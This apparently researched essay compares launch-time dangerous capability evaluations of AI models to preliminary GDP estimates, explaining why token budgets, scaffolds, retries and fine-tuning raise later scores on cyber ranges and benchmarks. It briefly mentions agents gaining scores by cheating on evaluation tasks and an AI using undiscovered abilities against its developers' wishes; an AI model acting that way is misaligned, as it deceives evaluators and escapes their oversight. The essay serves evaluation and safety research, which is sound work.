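# Launch-time evaluations of dangerous AI capabilities as preliminary estimates: why later testing raises them and how to forecast the revision

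## What a preliminary estimate is, and what a launch evaluation estimates

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model has abilities that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run these tests around the time they release a model, as do some government institutes and independent research groups. The results help determine who may use the model and what safeguards it needs.

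The same model often scores higher a few months later because someone has let it work longer on each task, given it better software or trained it a little further. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, report that OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the memory flaws in a security test. With new software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

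A government's first figure for national output rests on incomplete data, and the statistical agency revises it as more data arrive. Economists have spent decades measuring these revisions and asking whether anyone could have predicted them. If a launch evaluation is also a first estimate, a regulator could ask what a later score is likely to be, given the launch score. No published work appears to apply the economists' methods to dangerous capability evaluations, so the analogy is still untested.

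### How evaluators test a model

Many of these evaluations test an agent, which is a language model connected to software called a scaffold. A language model by itself only reads and writes text. The scaffold gives it tools, such as a command line, keeps a memory of what it has done, and feeds back each result so that the model can choose its next step. Evaluators give the agent a task and a token budget, which is the maximum number of tokens the model may read and write during one attempt. Tokens are short fragments of text, often a word or part of a word. A program or a person then scores the attempt.

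*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports tests of an Anthropic model by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. Some tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden flag. The harder tasks were cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker must work through step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. In ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms, so the result describes an attack on a weak target.

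METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, a research non-profit, evaluates a new model. Staff first try the model on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a scaffold and fix failures that have little to do with ability. They then launch six independent runs for each task in a larger, separate test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent got its score by cheating, and check whether the token budget was large enough. The process takes at least one to two weeks. METR converts the results into a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%.

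Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show what it can do. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the usual techniques, including prompts that encourage planning, access to tools, picking the best of several answers, agent scaffolds, and groups of model copies that criticise one another. Evaluators may also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a narrow kind of task.

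Poor elicitation lowers a model's score for reasons that a determined user could quickly fix. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones. A failure is spurious if a bug fix or a small amount of training would remove it, as when a bug in the agent's code cuts off the task instructions or the model refuses on ethical grounds. A failure is real if it has no obvious fix and nobody knows whether more effort would help, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. METR described these categories as informed guesses that it had not confirmed by experiment. Still, they suggest that later gains could come from fixing spurious failures that the launch team missed, or from inventing better methods that overcome "real" ones.

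### How statisticians issue and revise output figures

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publishes the figures for national output. Its headline measure used to be gross national product (GNP), the value of what the country's residents produce, and is now gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what the country produces within its borders. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) studied GNP growth between 1975 and 1982 and set out the schedule the bureau followed for each quarter.

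The bureau made a "flash" estimate 15 days before the quarter ended, which it began releasing to the public in September 1983. It made the preliminary estimate 15 days after the quarter ended, when it had all three months of data only for consumer spending on goods and for business purchases of cars and trucks. It had two months of data for most of investment, government spending and trade, and it could not estimate corporate profits at all. It revised the estimate 45 days after the quarter ended and again at 75 days. It did not revise the quarter again until July, when it revised the previous three years using annual surveys and a tabulation of business tax returns. About once every five years it carried out a benchmark revision, using data collected less often, such as the census of manufacturing.

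The current schedule looks much the same. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), the first estimate of annualized growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.0%, the second was 1.6% and the third was 2.1%. The Bureau's *Release Schedule* lists the first estimate for the fourth quarter on 28 January 2027 and the second on 25 February. The Bureau also still makes annual revisions, according to its *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026).

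Economists use "vintage" to mean the value of an estimate as it stood on a given date, so 1.6% is one vintage of growth in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.1% is a later one. A revision is the later estimate minus the earlier one. A nowcast is an estimate of a present quantity made before full information about it is available. A revision counts as news if nobody could have predicted it when the earlier estimate came out. Noise is measurement error in the earlier estimate, unrelated to the true value, which later estimates remove. Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to estimates of US output were large and looked mostly like news.

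The same vocabulary fits an evaluation fairly well. Training leaves a model with a fixed set of numbers, its weights, which determine how it responds. Write $y_0$ for the launch estimate, the score that evaluators measure at or just before release. Write $y_h$ for the score of the same weights $h$ months later. The revision is then

$$y_h - y_0$$

If a model completes 30% of attempts at launch and 45% a year later, the revision $y_{12} - y_0$ is 15 percentage points.

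| Output statistics | Capability evaluation |
|---|---|
| Growth in a finished quarter | What a fixed set of weights can do |
| Preliminary estimate, 15 days after the quarter | Launch estimate, $y_0$ |
| 45-day and 75-day estimates, July revisions | Later tests of the same weights, $y_h$ |
| Late data, such as surveys and tax returns | Larger token budgets, better scaffolds, further training |
| New definition of output at a benchmark revision | New tasks or new scoring rules |
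| No equivalent, since a finished quarter cannot change | New version of the model under the same name |

METR's 2024 guidelines came close to this idea. They proposed that evaluators project a model's capability, allowing for more elicitation, and declare that the projection will not fall far short of the truth. Someone should later measure the model's actual performance and compare it with the projection.

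The analogy is weakest in where the later information comes from. The bureau publishes its preliminary estimate after the quarter has ended, and later figures draw on fuller records of what was produced. An evaluator's later scores come from applying better methods to the same weights, and some of those methods may not exist at launch. Evaluators testing Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, could not have used a scaffold written in 2027.

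Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a developer can hire testers to imitate an attacker but can hardly hire enough people to reproduce the work of the whole machine learning research community, which keeps publishing better methods. The essay suggests forecasting these improvements or rerunning the evaluations as methods advance. Rerunning them helps only while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, because the developer can still respond if a new result looks dangerous. Once the weights are public, the developer has to rely mostly on the forecast.

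The contrast is only partial. Statistical methods also improve, and the 1980 benchmark revision, for example, used newly developed price data for defence purchases. Part of the later gain on an evaluation also comes from things that were already possible at launch, such as a larger token budget that the testers had no time or money to try. That part is much more like a late tax return, and it should be easier to predict than the effect of a method that nobody has invented yet.

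### Eventual capability needs a date, a user and a budget

A launch estimate should help to predict the model's eventual capability, meaning what the same weights can do by a stated later date for a stated kind of user with a stated budget. Eventual capability has no definite value unless all three are specified.

A capability curve plots a model's score against the token budget that evaluators allowed. On the AI Security Institute's (AISI) cyber ranges, the curve for Mythos Preview was still rising at 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to rise further beyond that, so the model has no single capability score on these tasks. In a later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI limited the same family of models to 2.5 million tokens per task on a different set of tests, one fortieth of the range budget. It used a fixed low cap to make models comparable over time,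 and because success rates without the cap were too high to calculate a time horizon. AISI also acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. Both budgets are defensible, but a reader can't interpret a score without knowing which budget was used. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found no documented token budget in 42 of 61 published evaluation setups, and no documented cost limit in 57.

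The user matters because people differ in what they can get out of a model. AISI's elicitation protocol notes that malicious actors vary in their technical skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A lone fraudster with a chatbot subscription and a state agency with stolen weights can therefore get very different capabilities out of the same model.

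Mankiw and Shapiro also had to choose a date for their "final" growth rates, and they used the figures as they stood in February 1985. They based their main results on quarters up to the end of 1982, because the "final" figures for more recent quarters had come out only shortly after the provisional ones and might still change a lot. Similarly, estimates for a model released two months ago have had far less time to be revised than estimates for one released two years ago. Comparing their revisions without allowing for that would make the newer model look better measured than it is.

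Given these three settings, we can separate three targets that people often confuse when they talk about what a model "can do".

One possible target is the best performance anyone could ever get from a model's weights. Barnett and Thiergart argue that no current evaluation can measure this. Completing a task shows that the model can do it, but when it fails, there is no principled way to tell whether better elicitation would have succeeded. Evaluations therefore give only lower bounds on capability. This target matters most for the risk that an AI system might act against its developers' wishes, since such a system might use abilities that no human tester had found.

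For deliberate misuse, an evaluation has less to establish, as Barnett and Thiergart also point out, because only capabilities that humans can elicit count. It should estimate the best that a plausible attacker could achieve. METR's guidelines aim for something close to this, the capability within reach after a plausible amount of further improvement, because someone may steal the weights or a company may publish them, and a widely available model will have many users trying many approaches. Redwood Research compares the testers' labour and skill with the attackers'. A team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than the lone-wolf terrorists it stands in for, and it can read the same published research. The comparison is much harder for a state attacker, whose abilities are largely secret. If the weights leak, the testers also lose advantages such as exclusive access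 to a version of the model without safety training.

The third target is typical use, meaning what ordinary customers achieve with ordinary tools. This need not be the lowest of the three, since a software company may spend far more tokens on a task than a small criminal group could afford.

All three targets appear in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that AI developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to minimise the risk of under-elicitation, which points towards the best anyone could do. They also agree to at least match the elicitation abilities of relevant misuse actors and to match the context in which they expect people to use the model. These requirements are sensible, but they can produce three different scores for the same model weights, so a score that meets the code still needs a label saying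 which target it estimates.

A properly labelled target might be the share of attempts at "The Last Ones" that these weights complete by April 2027 when a criminal group runs them with public scaffolds and up to 500 million tokens an attempt. These numbers are invented. A later test could show whether a forecast of this quantity was right, which is impossible for a forecast of what the model can "really" do.

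### Four reasons a published score changes

Published scores move for several reasons, and some of them have nothing to do with elicitation. A total revision $R$ between two published figures splits into four parts:

$$R = E + T + S + C$$

Here $E$ is better elicitation, $T$ is a change in the tasks or the scoring, $S$ is a correction to the statistics and $C$ is a change in the model's weights. The split is an accounting convenience, and no evaluator reports results this way. Only $E$ bears on what a fixed model will turn out to be able to do, so anyone comparing revisions across models has to remove the other three first. Luck also affects every score, because an agent that repeats the same ten attempts will rarely get exactly the same result.

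METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the choice of tasks can change an estimate. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full set of tasks. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the figure dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few machine learning research tasks, on which the model did unusually well, accounted for almost all of the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the drop shows that a small number of tasks can change the result a lot. An evaluator who switched from one task set to the other between two reports would revise the estimate by almost five hours without learning anything new about the model.

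The same METR analysis covers a purely statistical correction. METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to how its chance of success falls as tasks get longer, then finding the task length at which that chance is 50%. Until March 2026, a penalty term in METR's code made every fitted curve slightly too shallow, which raised the 50% horizon for strong models. Removing the term lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

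Mythos Preview is the best example of a changed model. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights from some point in its training. The checkpoint that AISI tested for its April 2026 report completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and never completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which centres on industrial control systems. In May, AISI researchers reported that a newer checkpoint had completed the first range in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. Treating the two checkpoints as one model would give a revision of 30 percentage points on the first range in about a month. AISI said that it had tested a newer checkpoint, and noted that later versions of one model can shift its estimates of what frontier AI can do. The weights were different, so the gap belongs in $C$. Some of it may also be luck. If the two checkpoints had been equally able, nine successes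 in twenty attempts would still split at least as unevenly as three and six about 37% of the time.

Economists also had to exclude changes that were not really revisions. At a benchmark revision, the BEA sometimes changes what counts as output. Mankiw and Shapiro give the hypothetical example of a decision to include the work of homemakers, which would raise GNP without correcting any mistake. They kept such changes out of their results by using series that the BEA maintains on consistent definitions. However, they suspected that converting the figures to consistent definitions had distorted those from before 1976, which had gone through two benchmark revisions.

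An evaluator can similarly rerun the old weights on the old tasks under the old scoring rules, and recalculate both scores with the same code before subtracting one from the other. This is easier if the evaluator keeps its old tasks and publishes a dated list of corrections, as METR does.

Fine-tuning is hard to classify because it is a form of elicitation but also changes the weights. It makes sense to classify it by who does the training and what they start from. If a user with a stated budget fine-tunes the launch weights, any gain counts as elicitation, because the user could have achieved it with access to only those weights. If the developer trains the model further and releases the result under the old name, the result is a new model for forecasting purposes and needs its own launch estimate. Regulators still have good reason to worry about it, since it may be the version customers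 now receive.

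## How the token budget changes measured capability

The easiest way to raise a model's score after launch is to give it a larger token budget, which takes money but almost no skill. The weights, tasks and scaffold stay the same, so the whole gain counts as elicitation.

### Why a cap lowers scores

An agent can fail a task by submitting a wrong answer or by running out of tokens while still working. Pass-or-fail scoring gives both a zero, but running out of tokens is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

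Statisticians call this problem censoring. If a patient is alive at the end of a five-year medical trial, the researchers know only that the patient survived at least five years. Recording the patient as having died on the last day would underestimate survival. Similarly, when an attempt hits a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the evaluator knows only that the agent needed more than 2.5 million, if it could have finished at all.

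Suppose attempt $i$ first succeeds after $\kappa_i$ tokens, with $\kappa_i$ infinite if the agent would never succeed. For $N$ attempts, the score at budget $B$ is the share that succeed in time:

$$S(B) = \frac{\text{number of attempts with } \kappa_i \le B}{N}$$

Suppose a model makes five attempts that would succeed after 0.5, 1, 4, 8 and 40 million tokens. The same model would score 40% if each attempt were capped at 2.5 million tokens, 80% at 10 million, and 100% at 50 million.

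A cap does the most damage on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the length of a task with the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve it, for 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's capture-the-flag challenges. The relationship is roughly a power law:

$$\text{tokens needed} \approx c \times (\text{human time})^{\alpha}$$

Here $c$ is a constant and AISI's fitted exponent $\alpha$ is between about 0.7 and 1.0. If $\alpha$ is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens, and if $\alpha$ is 0.7, it needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off attempts at the longest tasks first, while still allowing full attempts at short ones.

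AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. These are only a loose guide, because going from a minute to an hour multiplies the tokens by roughly 1,000, while the exponents imply that it should multiply them by at most 60. The data also exclude tasks that no agent has solved. If some of those need more tokens than anyone has tried, token needs could rise more steeply with task length than the data show.

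The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six cyber tasks that the institute expected to take a human expert at least eight hours each. With a cap of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. It solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. The capped result alone would have understated the model's ability on that task. But the first five tasks took far fewer tokens than AISI's round figures would suggest, which fits its warning that the minimum token budget may fall as models improve.

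A longer run can show whether cut-off attempts were on their way to success. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), which tests whether models can break encryption schemes, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 sixteen hours per task instead of two. A time limit works in the same way as a token limit. The longer run changed 57 results, and in roughly 49 of them the two-hour run had already found the weakness but had run out of time to finish a search, choose a workable method, or write and debug the code. For one scheme, the model had worked out the whole attack in two hours but had not coded it, and the finished attack ran in seconds.

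The model failed another 386 tasks under both token limits, although it got further on them in the longer runs. The experiment therefore supports the censoring explanation for most of the results that changed, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining tasks the model would complete with a still larger budget.

### What happened on seven benchmarks

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* is the broadest test of this effect so far. In the main experiment, the researchers tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. They added earlier AISI data from two cyber tests, a set of 71 capture-the-flag challenges (ten models) and the cyber range "The Last Ones" (five models). The two parts cover twelve different models in total, because some appear in both.

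The researchers changed three things together. First, they raised the token budget on the main benchmarks to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual default. Second, they used context compaction. A model can only read a limited amount of text at once, so when the record of its work passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier part with the model's own summary. Third, they let the model submit up to 999 answers per attempt instead of one. Another language model ended the attempt if the same answer was submitted three or more times in different words.

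Each model made five independent attempts at each task without feedback, and five more with automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct. The table compares the typical budget in published evaluations with the largest budget in the experiment. Where published budgets vary, it uses the top of their range as the baseline.

| Benchmark | Budgets compared (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
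|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Because the budget increases were so unequal, the last column uses the published gains to calculate the gain per tenfold increase. By that measure, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath. Its raw gain suggests that more tokens would add almost nothing, but its budget rose by only about a third. The starting budget also explains an apparent conflict with AISI, which reports a rise of about 25% on the two software benchmarks. AISI started from 1 million tokens, well below the largest published budgets.

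Results vary widely around these averages. The gain on FrontierMath has a spread of 11 points either way, and the researchers used only twelve of its problems.

The researchers also checked whether each curve was still rising at the largest budget. They measured the gain over the last doubling of the budget, converted it to a gain per tenfold increase, and called the curve flat if this was less than one percentage point. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million. FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro gave mixed results.

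On "The Last Ones", three of the five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had levelled off at a low score, and the newest, Mythos Preview, at a high one. AISI's April report had found Mythos Preview still improving at 100 million tokens, but the later data come from the newer checkpoint, which had less of the network left to take over.

HealthBench is the clear exception. All six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and hundreds of times as many made almost no difference. The models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or the automated grader may have failed to recognise better answers. The flat curve still isn't a firm ceiling, because splitting the same total budget between ten separate attempts and keeping the best raised the share of questions on which a model reached a middling score from 50% to 78%. A patient, however, would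 have no grader to pick the best of the ten answers.

### What happens between and beyond the tested budgets

Many of these curves are close to straight lines when the budget is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points. This is surprising at first, because a single task usually goes from unsolved to solved over a fairly narrow range of budgets.

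*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains the smooth total through the curves for individual tasks. For a given model and task, the number of tokens needed varies little on a logarithmic scale, so each task has a steep S-shaped curve. The steep part falls at different budgets for different tasks, so the average rises gradually. *EdgeBench* (2026) also found jagged curves for single tasks and a smooth S-shaped average in agents learning from real-world environments.

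If this is right, a straight line is only the middle of an S-curve, and its slope depends on which tasks the evaluator chose. Between 5 and 20 million tokens, scores will rise a lot on a benchmark with many tasks that need that much, and look flat on one with none. A model whose scores look flat might start improving again on a harder set of tasks.

There is also evidence that agents use very large budgets less well. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares a single long session with repeatedly starting from scratch and keeping the best result. It uses Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which repeated fresh starts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. Several agents gained rating faster than this at small budgets, but with the benchmarks pooled, every agent was gaining more slowly by the largest budgets. Extending a straight line from the first few million tokens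 to the first billion will therefore probably overestimate the revision.

### When the model learns that its answer is right

Feedback on whether an answer is correct can make a large budget much more useful. On Humanity's Last Exam, allowing repeated submissions raised the average score by 25 percentage points when models received feedback and by 9 when they did not. The difference was smaller on SWE-Bench Pro, where scores rose by 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect on eventual success.

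Feedback helps because the model no longer has to judge whether its own answers are correct. After a wrong answer it can keep trying, and after a correct one the attempt ends, so it can't go on to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Most people who ask a model a hard question can't give it this feedback because they don't know the answer.

The scoring of attempts without feedback was also generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any submitted answer was correct, even if the model had also submitted several wrong ones. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, since models tended to keep a correct solution once they had it.

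How much this matters depends on the dangerous capability. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked, because the program crashes or the password opens the account. According to the paper, feedback is most realistic where something outside the model, such as running code or a formal proof, can check the answer. A person following a model's instructions for growing a pathogen might wait weeks for a result and then be unable to tell which step went wrong. A gain measured with instant feedback should count for much less for tasks like this.

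Even for hacking, the test conditions don't fully match real ones. A wrong answer in the tests only used up tokens, while a failed break-in on a defended network might alert the owner. AISI collected both sets of cyber data only when agents received feedback, so we can't tell from this study how much of the cyber gain depends on that feedback.

### Larger budgets in cyber tests

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments run alongside the security company Irregular. Until late 2025, a bigger token budget rarely changed the result of a cyber evaluation, because most models could not stay on task for long. Models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the cap from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too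 small to measure success rates precisely.

Almost any attacker could afford these token budgets. An attempt capped at 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Evaluators pay more because they have to repeat every task several times with every model. Because token prices tend to fall, a criminal group with a fixed amount of money can buy more tokens each year. Its eventual capability with the same model weights would then rise even if nobody invented a better method.

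The effect is larger on cyber ranges, where the agent must complete a chain of steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* evaluates seven models on "The Last Ones" and on a smaller industrial range. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" with 10 million tokens. It averaged 16 with 100 million tokens in AISI's April tests.

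Completing the whole attack took even more tokens, and according to AISI, no model managed it with a budget of less than 30 million. An evaluator who stopped every attempt at 10 million would have reported that Mythos Preview never took over the network, although it sometimes did with 100 million. That score would have been accurate for the smaller budget, but a regulator with a rule about full takeovers could have wrongly concluded from it that the model was incapable of one.

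AISI also recalculated time horizons on its narrower cyber tasks, counting an attempt as a success only if the agent finished within the token budget. For one recent model, the 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. For the most capable models, it rose from roughly 2 hours to 14.

In both cases, a budget 20 times as large made the horizon six or seven times as long. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law implies that this budget would be enough for tasks 20 times as long if the exponent is 1, and about 70 times as long if it is 0.7. The shortfall suggests that agents on long tasks also fail for reasons that extra tokens don't fix. The comparison is rough, because the power law describes the fewest tokens any agent needed to succeed, while the horizon describes reliable success by one agent.

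The 14-hour figure is the less reliable of the two results. When the AI Security Institute described its task suite in May, the longest task was 12 hours, and the Institute could not calculate uncapped horizons. The later estimate uses a fitting method with a penalty term, which gives a finite answer even when a model solves nearly every task. If the suite hadn't gained longer tasks by then, 14 hours is an extrapolation that depends partly on the penalty. The safer conclusion is that at 50 million tokens the best models were nearly too capable for the suite to measure.

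### Running only the failures again

Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, found a similar jump with different tasks. It applied METR's time horizon method to 291 hacking tasks, with ten security professionals helping to estimate how long each would take a person. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours. Raising the budget from 2 million to 10 million tokens per task increased the horizon to 10.5 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

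*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a third-party summary, reports that Lyptus gave the larger budget only to the tasks that the model had failed. This saves money, and a model that solved a task with 2 million tokens could presumably solve it with 10 million. But it also gives the failed tasks a second attempt, which helps even if the budget stays the same.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt. It solves half of them the first time. Running the failures again with the same budget solves half of what is left, and the score rises to 75%. In general, if the chance of success is $p$, a second attempt at the failures gives

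$$p + (1-p)\,p = 1 - (1-p)^2$$

A second attempt adds less when the model is more likely to solve some tasks than others. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, a second attempt adds nothing. Real benchmarks fall between this extreme and the case where the model has the same chance of solving every task.

Allowing a second attempt could account for much of the change in a time horizon. The new 50% horizon is the task length at which at least one of two attempts succeeds half the time, which requires only a 29% chance of success per attempt. How much longer those tasks are depends on how gradually success falls with length. Suppose that success falls along the usual logistic curve and that the model's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon, an invented but plausible ratio. A second attempt would then multiply the 50% horizon by up to 2.8, from 3.1 hours to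 about 8.6, with no extra tokens per attempt. The increase would be smaller if some tasks of the same length were harder for the model than others.

The jump to 10.5 hours is good evidence that the original figure was too low for an attacker who can try more than once with more tokens, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the extra tokens. The summary lists no task longer than 6.8 hours, so the 10.5-hour horizon is another extrapolation.

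There are two easy ways to separate the effect of a larger budget from the effect of a second attempt. An evaluator can also rerun the failures at the old budget to measure how much a second attempt adds by itself. Or the evaluator can run every attempt with the large budget from the start and record how many tokens each success took, as in the study of seven benchmarks. The same attempts then give the score at any smaller cap, with no extra tries at any budget. This second method works as long as the agent doesn't pace itself according to its budget.

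Extra attempts are still worth measuring because a real attacker can often make them, but the evaluator has to report how many attempts the model had.

### How a cap distorts the trend

Evaluators also use time horizons to estimate how fast AI is improving, usually as the number of months the horizon takes to double. A token cap changes this estimate only if it shortens some models' horizons by a larger proportion than others'.

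The token budget held early models back very little. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that every model it studied did better with more tokens, but that most stopped improving well below their token limits. More recent models keep improving for longer, so testing them under the same cap understates their capability more. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cyber time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

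If the horizon doubles every 5 months under the low cap, a trend 60% steeper doubles it about every 3 months. Over a year, the ratio between the two horizons grows by a factor of about 2.7. So if the larger budget makes today's best horizon seven times as long, it would have made the best horizon of a year ago only about 2.6 times as long. A forecaster who applied last year's factor to this year's launch estimate would correct it far too little.

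Researchers disagree about why a low token cap lowers newer models' scores more. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds no consistent trend in the gain per token, although the largest useful budget has grown over time. The study of seven benchmarks suggests that the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark. Newer models gained much more from each tenfold increase in tokens on the capture-the-flag challenges, but there was little or no such pattern on Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. Either finding would explain the trend, because a low cap also lowers the score more for a model that keeps gaining at the same rate up to a larger budget.

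In November 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The token cap was still 2.5 million, so a larger budget can't explain the change. AISI describes it as an acceleration in the models themselves. Leaving out any single model gives an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend, again under the cap.

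The change from 8 to 4.7 months therefore came from comparing more models under the same limit, while the 60% difference came from comparing the same models under different limits. Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 would be a mistake because the two estimates cover different periods. The faster doubling time is also not a revision to any existing model, since a new model with a longer horizon can change the trend without changing what older models can do.

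## How scaffolds, prompts and further training change measured capability

A larger token budget lets the same agent do more work. Evaluators and users can also change the agent by rewriting its prompts, replacing its scaffold (which many papers call a "harness") or training the model a little further. These changes take skill as well as money, so it is harder to predict how much they will raise a launch score.

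### Five ways to improve a finished model

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) sorts such changes into five types. Tool enhancements teach a model to use a new tool, such as a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text it receives, for example by asking it to reason step by step. Scaffolding enhancements are programs that organise the model's reasoning and pass information between copies of it. Solution choice enhancements produce several answers and pick one. Data enhancements create better data for fine-tuning. The types overlap, since many scaffolds also generate several answers and choose between them.

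Davidson and colleagues converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, because ten extra points on a mathematics test may mean something different from ten extra points on a general knowledge test. The compute-equivalent gain is how many times more training compute (the total calculation used to train a model) a developer would need to get the same improvement without the enhancement.

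To calculate it, a researcher takes a model trained with compute $C$, adds the enhancement and measures the new score. The researcher then estimates $C'$, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach that score. The gain is

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Toolformer, for example, is a small language model that its makers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. Its original training took about $1.5 \times 10^{22}$ calculations. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, a much larger model without the tools, whose training took about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$. So

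$$\text{CEG} > \frac{3.1 \times 10^{23}}{1.5 \times 10^{22}} \approx 21$$

The result is a lower bound because Toolformer outperformed GPT-3, so matching Toolformer would presumably take even more compute. Teaching Toolformer to use the tools took only about 0.1% of the compute used in its original training.

The figure is rough. The definition assumes that developers trained both models as efficiently as possible, but GPT-3's training was inefficient by later standards. A better-trained model might have matched Toolformer with less compute than GPT-3 used. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they were more confident in the overall pattern than in any single estimate.

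| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | More than 20 | 1 |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | 10 |
| Scaffolding | An agent that searches through possible solutions | More than 10 | About 80 |
| Solution choice | A second model rates 100 answers and submits the best | More than 26 | 200 |
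| Data | Fine-tuning on a larger model's explanations | About 10 | 1 |

Most of the enhancements studied had a gain above 5, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some of the gains in the table come partly from using more compute when the model runs, so they overlap with the effect of a larger token budget.

The gains can also be very narrow. Training a model to follow instructions produced a compute-equivalent gain of more than 3,900 on instruction following but no gain on many other language tests. A large gain in arithmetic is therefore weak evidence that the same method would help with a cyber attack.

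### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In March 2024, METR published an experiment on how much modest effort could raise an agent's score. It used 195 tasks from 12 families, including repairing servers, writing small programs, answering questions using the web, and two very easy hacking challenges. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by that limit.

METR gave the raw version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, a basic scaffold with two tools, and it completed 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, completed 30% in the same scaffold. That improvement was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold.

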